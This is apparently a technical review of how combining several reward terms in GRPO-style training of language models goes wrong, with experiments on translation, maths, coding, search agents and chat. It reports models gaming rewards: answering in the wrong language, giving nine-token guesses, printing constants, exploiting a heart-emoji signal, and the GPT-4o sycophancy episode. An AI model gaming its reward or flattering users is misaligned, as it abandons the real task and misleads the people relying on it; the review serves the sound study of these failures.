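| Llama | 0.65 / 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.90 / 0.69 | 35.6% / 68.8% |
| Sarashina | 0.66 / 0.62 / 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.86 / 0.76 | 66.0% / 76.8% |
| Qwen | 0.67 / 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.74 / 0.67 | 53.0% / 88.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models, but the judge rated only Llama as worse overall. Llama first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing in Japanese. Given a sentence about how technology had changed people's lives, it wrote a simplified version in English that scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. Llama trained with MO-GRPO answered in Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

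The English sentence has a total reward of 1.56 and the Japanese one 1.09, so GRPO was following the reward correctly, and even a perfect optimiser of the equal-weight sum would choose the English. Failing to translate lowered the BLEURT score by only 0.12 but raised the jReadability score by 0.59. Across the four domains of the test set, the standard deviation of Llama's readability scores was two to four times that of its accuracy scores. Normalising the scores separately in effect changed the objective to one that suited the task better.

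A flaw in the readability term also contributed, because the term rewarded text it should not have applied to. Ichihara and colleagues repaired such a flaw in a parallel experiment on Chinese. Llama wrote something other than Chinese in 14.7% of cases before training, 68.7% after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. When they added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, GRPO's rate of such text fell to 1.2%, and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to the 74.0% that MO-GRPO achieved with the same penalty. Most of the damage in that case came from this flaw, which the term's wide spread led the model to exploit.

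Giving terms equal influence can also leave a model almost unchanged. In a test on following general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that favours long answers with a term for matching a reference length. MO-GRPO raised Llama's reward-model score only from 5.26 to 5.28 and left its length score at 0.42, while GRPO raised the reward-model score to 5.56 and lowered the length score to 0.37. The researchers regard staying near the starting point as the right outcome when two important terms conflict, but developers who wanted better answers would have gained almost nothing.

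### How small differences become large advantages

Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes a second problem, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe as a loss of information. Suppose a group contains two outputs, each of which can earn one point for correctness and one for format. The advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 (using the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of outputs). An output that satisfies both terms when the other satisfies neither therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that is better on a single term.

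When rewards are normalized within a group of two outputs, any difference in total reward gives normalized scores of ±0.71, whether the difference is 2 points or 0.002. A term with tiny scores can therefore completely control training in groups where the other terms are constant. Wang (2026) found in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* that this can ruin an agent.

Wang, an independent researcher, trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Completing a task earned 10 points and failing earned none. Because success was rare early on, Wang added a small reward at every step for predicting the next observation:

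r(t) = λ·(Φ_t − Φ_(t−1))

Φ_t, between 0 and 1, is the accuracy of the prediction at step t, and λ was 0.1. Adding these rewards over an episode cancels the intermediate values and leaves λ·(Φ_T − Φ_0), where T is the last step. The term can therefore change an episode's total by at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success, which would usually be considered almost harmless.

GRPO did not use that total in Wang's set-up. The software pooled the individual steps of four attempts at the same task, up to 200 steps in all, and divided by the standard deviation of the pool. Gains and losses in prediction accuracy cancel in the total, but they still vary from step to step. If all four attempts fail, the task reward is the same at every step, and only the prediction term and a small penalty for invalid actions vary. Suppose accuracy changes by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 at four steps. With λ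 at 0.1, the rewards are −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, their standard deviation is 0.022, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With λ at 0.01, the rewards and their standard deviation shrink tenfold, so the advantages stay the same. Lowering the weight has no effect as long as the prediction term supplies most of the remaining variation.

Wang confirmed this with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In each case, the largest advantages in groups where every attempt failed were between 7 and 9, and every run ended at a 0% or 1% success rate. The agents had learned to predict their next observation perfectly by staying in familiar situations until the 50-step limit. As successes became rarer, more groups failed entirely, which strengthened the pressure towards predictability. On a final test of 140 games, the four-billion-parameter model completed 42.9% of tasks without the prediction term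 and 0.7% with it.

Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation prevented the collapse, and the model completed 52.9% of tasks. The prediction term still did not help, since the same method completed 57.9% without it. Most of Wang's variants used one random seed, and all the main comparisons used one family of models, so small differences between variants mean little. The collapse was more consistent, occurring in eleven runs that varied model size, group size and λ, and also on a second task, a simulated online shop.

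### When the division helps and when it harms

Liu and colleagues address the loss of information with GDPO, a method close to MO-GRPO. It normalises each term within its group, adds the results, and then normalises the sums across the whole batch so that advantages do not grow with the number of terms. In the example with two outputs, totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.71 before the batch step, but totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.41.

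GDPO preserves less information than the paper suggests. The paper considers three outputs that each earn a total reward of 1, two for correctness and one for format, and states that GDPO would give these outputs non-zero advantages. Each term does produce non-zero advantages on its own, but an output scores 1 on one term exactly when it scores 0 on the other, so the normalised scores are opposites and cancel if the weights are equal.

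Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a language model writes requests to external software. The correctness term ranged from −3 to 3, and the format term was either 0 or 1. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 for 100 steps on about 4,000 examples, with four outputs per question, and averaged the results of five runs on a public benchmark.

| Model and training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
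|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did modestly better than GRPO on every measure here. Omitting the division by the standard deviation fixed the problem for Wang's agents, but it left the tool-calling model unable to produce the required format at all (third row).

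Ichihara and colleagues had already proved that omitting the division cannot correct an imbalance within a group, because it multiplies every advantage in the group by the same number and leaves each term's correlation with the advantage unchanged. It does change how much one group counts relative to another. In Wang's experiments, groups in which only the prediction term varied kept their tiny differences and had little influence, as the size of the reward implied they should. In tool calling, a similar change may have hurt because the format term had a sixth of the range of the correctness term, yet developers needed the model to learn it. On this reading, which Liu and colleagues did not test, the division helps when a term's small scale is accidental and harms when it is deliberate.

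Wang also tried normalising the prediction term separately and then multiplying it by λ, as in GDPO. This kept the agents from collapsing, but the term still hurt performance. The agents completed 27.9% and 32.1% of tasks in two runs, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% in the matching runs without the term.

### Noise in a nearly constant term

Normalising a term to a standard deviation of 1 stretches all its differences, including meaningless ones. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a measured reward as true quality plus noise, so its variance is the sum of their variances. If all the outputs are about equally good, most of the variation is noise, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that noise into advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

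They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a learned quality score, with and without the division. Omitting the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing prompts. On maths problems with an exact score of 0 or 1, the division made little difference. These experiments normalised a single combined reward, but the same arithmetic applies to each term that GDPO or MO-GRPO normalises.

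Wang's results suggest that the noise alone can harm training. When Wang replaced the prediction term with random numbers of the same variance, which the agents could not influence, success at the end of training fell from 49.5% to 23.4%. However, the agents did not get stuck at zero, presumably because they could not exploit the random numbers.

Even an exact term can gain too much influence when it is nearly constant. Suppose that 8 of 16 outputs are correct and 15 have the right format. If the two rewards are normalised separately, a correct answer gets +1 and a wrong one −1, while the right format gets +0.26 and the one badly formatted output gets −3.87. If that output is correct, its advantage is −2.87, compared with −0.74 for a wrong answer in the right format. A plain sum would give both outputs one point, but separate normalisation makes training discourage the correct answer almost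 four times as strongly as the wrong one.

Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, argue that GDPO already handles near-constant terms, because implementations add a small constant ε to the standard deviation before dividing. Their example is a format term on which every output scores 1, but such a term has no influence in any case. Adding ε matters only when the standard deviation is close to ε or smaller. In the group of 16, the standard deviation is 0.24, so an ε of 0.0001, the value in Ichihara and colleagues' code, changes almost nothing. Despite the amplified noise, training with GDPO made Chen and colleagues' visual question-answering models about 2% more accurate on average than training with GRPO.

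Ichihara and colleagues also tried estimating each term's mean and standard deviation once, on an earlier translation dataset, and keeping those values fixed instead of recalculating the spread for every group. This also prevented the readability failure and performed only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. They infer that reasonable relative scales matter more than normalising within each group. Fixed values leave a nearly constant term with little influence, but they can be wrong when the data change. In the later test set, for instance, readability scores differed considerably between news and social media.

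### What happens to the weights

Normalising each term separately also cancels any weight that developers apply to it beforehand, because the weight multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation. The earlier group of four answers shows this effect when correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1.

| Output | GRPO | Weights before separate normalisation | Weights after separate normalisation |
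|---|---|---|---|
| Long, right | +1.72 | +0.73 | +1.46 |
| Short guess, wrong | −0.48 | +0.42 | −0.42 |
| Short guess, wrong | −0.48 | +0.42 | −0.42 |
| Long, wrong | −0.76 | −1.58 | −0.62 |

With these weights, ordinary GRPO discourages the guesses. If developers apply the weights and then normalise each term, training reinforces the guesses, as it would if brevity and correctness had equal weight. Normalising each term is meant to prevent one from dominating, but here it undoes the weights that kept brevity from dominating.

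Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence is unsuitable when priorities differ, as with safety and style, or when one reward model is less reliable than another. They suggest multiplying the normalised terms by weights, as Liu and colleagues do in GDPO. The last column of the table shows that this discourages the guesses again. But the weight applies per standard deviation, so its effect per point of the original reward changes from group to group. When half the outputs are correct, a correct answer scores 2 standard deviations above a wrong one. When one in 16 is correct, the gap is 4.1, so the same weight makes correctness count about twice as much.

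Weights applied in this way can still steer a model. *Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) used GDPO to train a model that turns digital note data into short music programs, with a weight of 1 for reproducing the notes and 0.5 for readable code. With no weight on readability, the programs tended to list the music note by note. Larger readability weights made the code more readable but the reproduction less faithful, so the developers could choose a compromise.

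Terms that measure nearly the same thing can also dominate the reward together. If two of three normalised terms are identical and the third is independent, the identical terms each have a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, while the third has only 0.45. *CorrGRPO* (2026) uses the correlations between terms to normalise their sum. When applied to GDPO, however, this normalisation multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same factor, which changes the size of the update but not the balance between the terms.

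Developers who normalise each term separately still have to choose weights and check for duplicated terms. Liu and colleagues found that even then a model may favour whichever term is easier to satisfy, regardless of the weights.

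## Why does training favour the term that is easiest to satisfy?

A term can be easy to satisfy even if the model rarely satisfies it at the start. Before training, the Qwen3-1.7B model that Li and colleagues used answered 6.8% of held-out maths problems correctly on a single attempt. It kept 2.4% of its answers under 200 tokens and gave a negative final answer 0.7% of the time. The model earned the correctness reward most often, but rewards for brevity and negative answers each displaced correctness when added with equal weight. Those two terms were easier because a model can learn to satisfy them every time.

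### A model with three actions

Li and colleagues study this difference in a simplified training problem. For a single prompt, the policy chooses one of three actions, and a primary and an auxiliary term each pay 0 or 1. The auxiliary action stands for something like a short guess, and the primary action for an attempt to solve the problem. A third action, the null action, earns nothing. Two numbers describe how the first two differ:

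- Compatibility, η, is the chance that an answer satisfies both terms at once. It is the same for both actions.
- The primary success rate, ρ, is the chance that the primary action earns the primary point in the remaining cases.

| Action | Both points | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Auxiliary | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Primary | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

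A rule f combines the primary and auxiliary scores, in that order, into one reward. The paper's first theorem makes these assumptions:

- The rule is symmetric, so f(1,0) = f(0,1).
- One point earns more than none, and two points earn at least as much as one.
- Both η and ρ are below 1.
- Each group contains at least two outputs, and the step size is positive.
- Each update equals its average over all the groups that the policy could produce, which removes the luck of sampling.

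Under these assumptions, GRPO drives the probability of the auxiliary action to 1, whatever the starting probabilities. The sum and the average both satisfy the first two conditions. The reason is a gap in expected reward between the auxiliary and the primary action:

gap = (1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a reward that averages the two terms, the auxiliary action earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 on average. The primary action earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505, since it earns nothing in the remaining 9% of cases. The auxiliary action therefore earns 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045 more, even though it gives a correct answer only 10% of the time and the primary action gives one 91% of the time.

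The proof pairs the outcomes of the two actions and compares them. When both actions receive two points, they tie. When the primary action receives only the primary point, the auxiliary action receives only the auxiliary point, and these are equal by symmetry. When the primary action fails, the auxiliary action still receives a point. An output's GRPO advantage never falls when its reward rises, so the auxiliary action has the higher average advantage regardless of the other outputs in the group.

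Training can look healthy before this takes effect. Li and colleagues calculated the course of training for the example above, starting from probabilities of 0.5 for the null action, 0.05 for the auxiliary and 0.45 for the primary. At first, both useful actions earn more than the average reward. In the simplest form of the update, an action's gain is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, so the primary action gains almost eight times as much as the auxiliary one. Once the null action has nearly vanished, the average lies between the primary action's reward of 0.505 and the auxiliary action's 0.55, so training starts to lower the primary action's probability. With groups of eight, the auxiliary action reached a probability of 99% after 10,235 updates.

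If the true reward gives the two terms weights w_P and w_A, the takeover counts as reward hacking whenever ρ·w_P is greater than w_A. For example, if people weight correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the primary action is worth 0.83 to them and the auxiliary action 0.19.

The theorem describes only the end point of training, and it keeps ρ fixed. A real model improves at the task during training, which narrows the reward gap between the two actions and slows the shift towards the easier term. If ρ reaches 1, the two actions earn the same reward, and training favours whichever was more likely at the start. A short training run on a task that the model learns quickly may therefore end before the easier term dominates.

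### Why a small weight fails on hard prompts

The theorem requires equal credit for the two terms, so an obvious remedy is to give the auxiliary term less. Suppose that none of eight answers to a hard problem is correct and exactly one is short. If brevity has weight w, the short answer earns w and the others earn 0. The mean is w/8 and the standard deviation is w√7/8, so the short answer's advantage is

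(w − w/8) / (w√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The weight cancels, so the short answer receives the same reinforcement whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.1. Similarly, the small prediction reward in Wang's household tasks kept its full effect on training when every attempt failed.

Groups that contain a correct answer discourage short, wrong answers, but only weakly when correct answers are rare. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and that one of eight answers is correct and long, one is short and wrong, and six are neither correct nor short. The short answer then has an advantage of −0.08. It would take about 31 such groups to offset one group in which every answer was wrong and only one was short. The penalty is much larger when correct answers are common. A single short, wrong answer among seven correct ones has an advantage of −2.65.

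Even without this cancelling, a small auxiliary weight works only if the model succeeds often enough. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the primary action's expected reward exceeds the auxiliary action's by (1 − η)(0.9ρ − 0.1), so brevity has the higher expected reward once ρ falls below one in nine. Li and colleagues calculated GRPO's average updates for groups of eight with η = 0 and found that GRPO moves this threshold. The table gives the largest ratio of auxiliary to primary weight at which training still settles on the primary action.

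| ρ | By expected reward | GRPO, starting mostly with the primary action | GRPO, starting mostly with the auxiliary action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

Under GRPO, the auxiliary weight can be larger than expected reward would suggest on easy prompts, but it must be smaller on hard ones. The zero means that even a ratio of 0.001 was too large. When ρ was 0.2 or lower, that ratio also failed from the better starting point. At ρ = 0.2, a primary weight of 0.9 and an auxiliary weight of 0.1 would still favour the primary action by expected reward, but not under GRPO.

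Hard prompts are common. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B failed all four attempts on 86% of the held-out problems, and Qwen3-4B failed all four on 92%. *COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a variant of GRPO, reports a similar result for a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on another maths dataset. After 60 training steps, all six of the model's answers were still wrong on 56% of the prompts.

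This calculation would explain why reducing the weight of the negative-answer term only delayed the collapse of Qwen3-1.7B. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, that model ended with 40-token answers and solved 20.2% of problems within four attempts, slightly more than with equal weights but far fewer than when trained on correctness alone. The calculation does not explain why Qwen3-4B, at the same weight, collapsed with the brevity term but not with the negative-answer term.

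Without the division by the standard deviation, the weight no longer cancels, so the threshold returns to one in nine. But Li and colleagues trained that version only with equal weights, so they did not test whether it makes a small weight safe.

### What happened in training

The training runs used GRPO for 500 steps, almost always without a KL penalty. For the maths runs, Li and colleagues took hard problems from a public collection, capped answers at 512 tokens and tested the models on 1,498 other problems. They measured pass@4, the share of problems a model solves at least once in four attempts. Each cell below gives the result for Qwen3-1.7B, then Qwen3-4B.

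| Training | With the brevity term | With the negative-answer term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% / 7.6% | 14.0% / 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% / 63.4% | 48.1% / 63.4% |
| Average of the two terms | 13.8% / 22.0% | 2.6% / 4.1% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% / 21.3% | 4.0% / 61.6% |
| Each term normalised separately (MO-GRPO) | 15.1% / 21.7% | 3.3% / 2.1% |
| Average, without dividing by the standard deviation | 17.4% / 21.2% | 3.6% / 3.9% |
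| Auxiliary weight adjusted to meet a target | 14.0% / 22.2% | 3.5% / 4.0% |
| Lower of the two scores | 14.2% / 21.9% | 38.7% / 5.1% |

When the reward averaged correctness with brevity, both models' answers shrank to nine tokens. Qwen3-4B was right 20.7% of the time with one attempt and only 22.0% with four, which suggests that it repeated nearly the same guess each time. When the reward averaged correctness with negative answers, both models gave a negative answer at least 99.9% of the time.

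The brevity result for Qwen3-4B is a failure only compared with what training could have achieved. The untuned model did even worse than bare guessing, probably because many of its answers hit the 512-token cap before reaching a result. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking by comparing the tuned model with the untuned one. If correctness is the true reward, the negative-answer runs would meet that definition, but the brevity run would not.

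MO-GRPO gives the reward terms equal influence but can still fail when one term is much easier to satisfy, so ease is a separate problem from spread. The theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, because the method normalises the terms before adding them. In the three-action model with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO can settle on the primary action if η is above 0.18, depending on where it starts. It collapsed in all the Qwen training runs.

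The run with an adjustable weight suggests that a collapse can outlast the reward that caused it. This method raises the auxiliary weight until half the outputs satisfy the term, then lowers it. Once the model exceeded that target, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps and training continued on correctness alone, but the outputs were still nine-token guesses at the end. This is probably because a model that always gives the same guess always earns the same reward, so GRPO has no differences to learn from.

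Using the lower of the two scores as the reward fails for another reason, because it gives no reward for satisfying only one term. When the terms are correctness and brevity, a long correct answer scores no higher than a wrong one, and the easiest way to satisfy both is a short, lucky guess.

### Programs, other models and more terms

Li and colleagues found the same failure in programming, where correctness meant passing every test. They trained on 3,741 problems and evaluated on 185. One auxiliary term rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs could do, while another set the limit at 3 milliseconds, too short for any correct program.

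| Model | Untrained | Correctness only | Averaged with the 60 ms term | Averaged with the 3 ms term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.6% | 32.5% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9% | 59.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |

Training with any of the four averaged rewards left the models worse at programming than before. With the 60-millisecond term, the smaller model's programs ran in 12 milliseconds on average, compared with 359 under correctness-only training, and the larger model's ran in 63, compared with 486. With the 3-millisecond term, 98.4% of the smaller model's programs and 91.4% of the larger model's finished within the limit. One program printed a constant without reading its input.

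The failure also occurs in models that start out performing well. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on problems selected to suit its ability, solved 87.3% of them within four attempts before training and 92.6% after training on correctness alone. When the reward averaged correctness with a term for negative answers, the model solved 7.5%. Qwen3-30B-A3B matched correctness-only training for most of a similar run, so stopping early would have hidden the problem. Its single-attempt accuracy then fell to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone.

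When the reward averaged scores for correctness, brevity and negative answers, the Qwen models fully satisfied the brevity and negative-answer terms but answered less than 2% of problems correctly. They became brief first and then began to give negative answers, so satisfying one easy term did not stop them from learning to satisfy another.

There were several exceptions, most of them involving brevity or the negative-answer term on one particular model:

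- Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the average of correctness and brevity, learned to reason within the 128-token limit. It and three similar Llama runs kept 55–62% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for correctness alone.
- Qwen3-30B-A3B fell to nine-token answers early in its brevity run, recovered, and then fluctuated. It ended at 57.9% accuracy.
- Qwen3-4B withstood the negative-answer term when training ignored that term in a random half of the groups. The smaller Qwen model did not.

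The Llama result fits the idea of compatibility. If a model can solve many problems within the limit, brevity and correctness conflict less and the failure is milder.

These experiments use only synthetic auxiliary terms. The brevity limit resembles one that a developer might set. Nobody would deliberately reward negative answers, but that term imitates a flaw in an automatic grader. The experiments show that an easy term can displace a hard one under common training methods, but they give little evidence of how often this happens with the rewards developers use. Li and colleagues also show that making the auxiliary reward conditional on correctness largely prevents the collapse.

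### Format and correctness

Many developers include a reward for correct formatting. Han and colleagues argue that formatting is much easier for a model to learn than reasoning, so it quickly learns the format but does little to improve its reasoning. All its outputs then score alike, and training stalls.

The closest experiment by Han and colleagues supports only part of this account. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on maths problems with a reward of 0 for an answer in the wrong format, 0.1 for a well-formatted wrong answer and 1 for a correct one. The model's formatting became stable within 40 steps, but it produced no correct answers and stopped improving, which they attribute to its limited ability. The reward also did not favour formatting over correctness. If one of six well-formatted answers had been correct, its advantage would have been √5, or 2.24, and that of each of the others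 −0.45. The easy term did not displace the hard one, because it was the only one the model could satisfy.

Formatting is not always easy either. Han and colleagues used the same reward to train two base models, which had not learned to follow instructions. The models never learned to keep to the required format, and their average reward was still below 0.1 after 300 steps.

A format term can also help. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found that adding one significantly improved language models that use a search engine while reasoning. A model can format an answer well without making it less correct, so η is high. An easy term like this is much less dangerous than one that a model satisfies by giving up on the task.

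### The search agent that stopped finding answers

Search agents are also a realistic example of the failure. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a sum of auxiliary terms was easier to exploit than a reward conditional on correctness, because the sum still gave wrong answers partial credit.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives a first-hand account of one such run. The agent was a four-billion-parameter model that searched Wikipedia to answer questions. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

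- the overlap between its answer and the reference answer, which measured correctness
- grounding, meaning how far the retrieved passages supported the answer
- a penalty for the number of searches
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for malformed search commands.

The last four terms did not depend on whether the answer was correct. At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference in about 26.8% of held-out cases. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding score to about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. It was making about one search per question, which kept the search penalty low. Verma says the agent learned to search a lot, but the logged figure suggests the opposite. An agent can score well on all four auxiliary terms by searching once and repeating something from the retrieved text.

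Around step 1,302, the agent's outputs grew until they hit the length limit, and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but the collapse recurred at step 1,416, so he blamed the structure of the reward.

The 6.9-percentage-point fall in exact matches is less certain than it looks, because it comes from a single run. Two evaluations of a later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. That gap is larger than the fall, and Verma has not resolved it. In a later comparison, an agent trained on the same kind of summed reward performed worse than one whose auxiliary rewards depended on correctness, but it did not collapse.

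Removing all the auxiliary terms was no better. An agent trained only on the correctness term searched excessively and collapsed, and Verma stopped that run at around step 600. His explanation is that the terms stop providing a useful signal at different times, so having several lets training continue after one stops helping. In this case the easy terms seem to have kept training going but also drawn it away from correct answers.

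## What does the failure look like in chat models?

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a composite reward that went wrong in ChatGPT. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, made it noticeably more sycophantic, so it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

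OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

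Adding a new reward term can weaken an old one even if the old term's weight stays the same, because the old term then has less influence on the total reward. Its influence falls further if the answers users like tend to score worse on it. Outsiders can't check whether this happened to GPT-4o, because OpenAI's account gives no weights or ablations (training runs that leave out one change at a time). OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It also says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, so the new reward signal may not have been the only cause.

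Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the model in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It launched the model because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a weak check because their metrics include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn those ratings should do well on them.

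The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### Does rewarding approval make a model sycophantic?

The closest public experiment comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a Meta AI chatbot user would react to a reply with a heart emoji. They used it to tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, alongside a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3. Three versions differed only in the weight on the heart reward, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

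| Weight on approval | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Approval made up 9% of the total weight in the middle version and 23% in the last. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so these are not quite shares of a single sum. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so the 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Safety scores also fell in both versions with an approval reward. Han and colleagues say that the method maintains helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% loss of helpfulness.

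The farewells came from a flaw in the signal, since people often use a heart to close a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Both approval-trained versions ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn when a user typed gibberish. With a weight of 0.1, "bye" became more common, but the researchers saw no such repetition. They found that trying several weights limited the problem effectively.

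Han and colleagues found that tone became more cheerful, but they did not measure sycophancy. Their reward model could have encouraged sycophancy, since it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) provides more direct evidence from before the GPT-4o update. In its simulated experiments, training on user feedback such as thumbs-up ratings led to significantly more harmful behaviour.

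Evidence also suggests that much of a model's sycophancy has another origin. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. The table gives the models' sycophancy rates before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Measure of sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
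|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy rate in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example answers. OLMo 3 had one of the largest later increases. Its agreement with users' opinions rose by another 11.7 points after preference training, during a final stage of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

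These results do not refute OpenAI's explanation. Yang and colleagues studied small models and fixed sets of preferences, not a live approval signal. Wang and colleagues cite a test of twelve models in which the larger ones were more sycophantic, apparently because they were better at inferring what the user believed. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from frontier models that had gone through preference training. If sycophancy is present before reward optimisation, though, a primary reward may be suppressing behaviour the model learned elsewhere. Weakening the influence of that reward could then be enough to bring out the sycophancy, even if GPT-4o learned nothing new from the thumbs-up ratings.

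### How much of the reward is length?

Length is easier to study than flattery because a program can count it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models with proximal policy optimisation on three sets of preferences: human judgements of long answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers, and synthetic preferences between dialogue replies. The models' responses grew longer on average in all three cases.

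To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Any gain within a bin must come from something other than length. They also trained models on a reward that measured nothing except length:

R = 1 − |length/L − 1|

L is a target length, at which the reward reaches its maximum of 1. The last two columns of the table show how often simulated annotators, built from language models, preferred the model's answers after tuning to its answers before tuning.

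| Preferences | Tokens before and after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 → 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical answers | 203 → 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| Dialogue | 59 → 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

On general questions, almost all of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. The technical answers were probably less affected because they were already close to the length limit. A reward for length alone did about as well as the learned reward in every setting.

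The annotators' preference for long answers cannot fully explain that last result. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the untuned model, the answers to general questions averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. The model trained on length alone wrote shorter answers, at 118 tokens, but won 56%. Without a KL penalty, its win rate dropped from 56% to 53% on general questions and from 64% to 51% on dialogue. The researchers suspect that the penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers with more description.

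With longer training, a model rewarded for length can start to get worse. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, rewarded a model with the number of words divided by 100, with no target length. They scored it throughout training with a strong 34-billion-parameter reward model that was not used to train it. This score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily. They point out that Singhal and colleagues had trained for at most 400 steps, so both results may be correct for the stage of training they covered.

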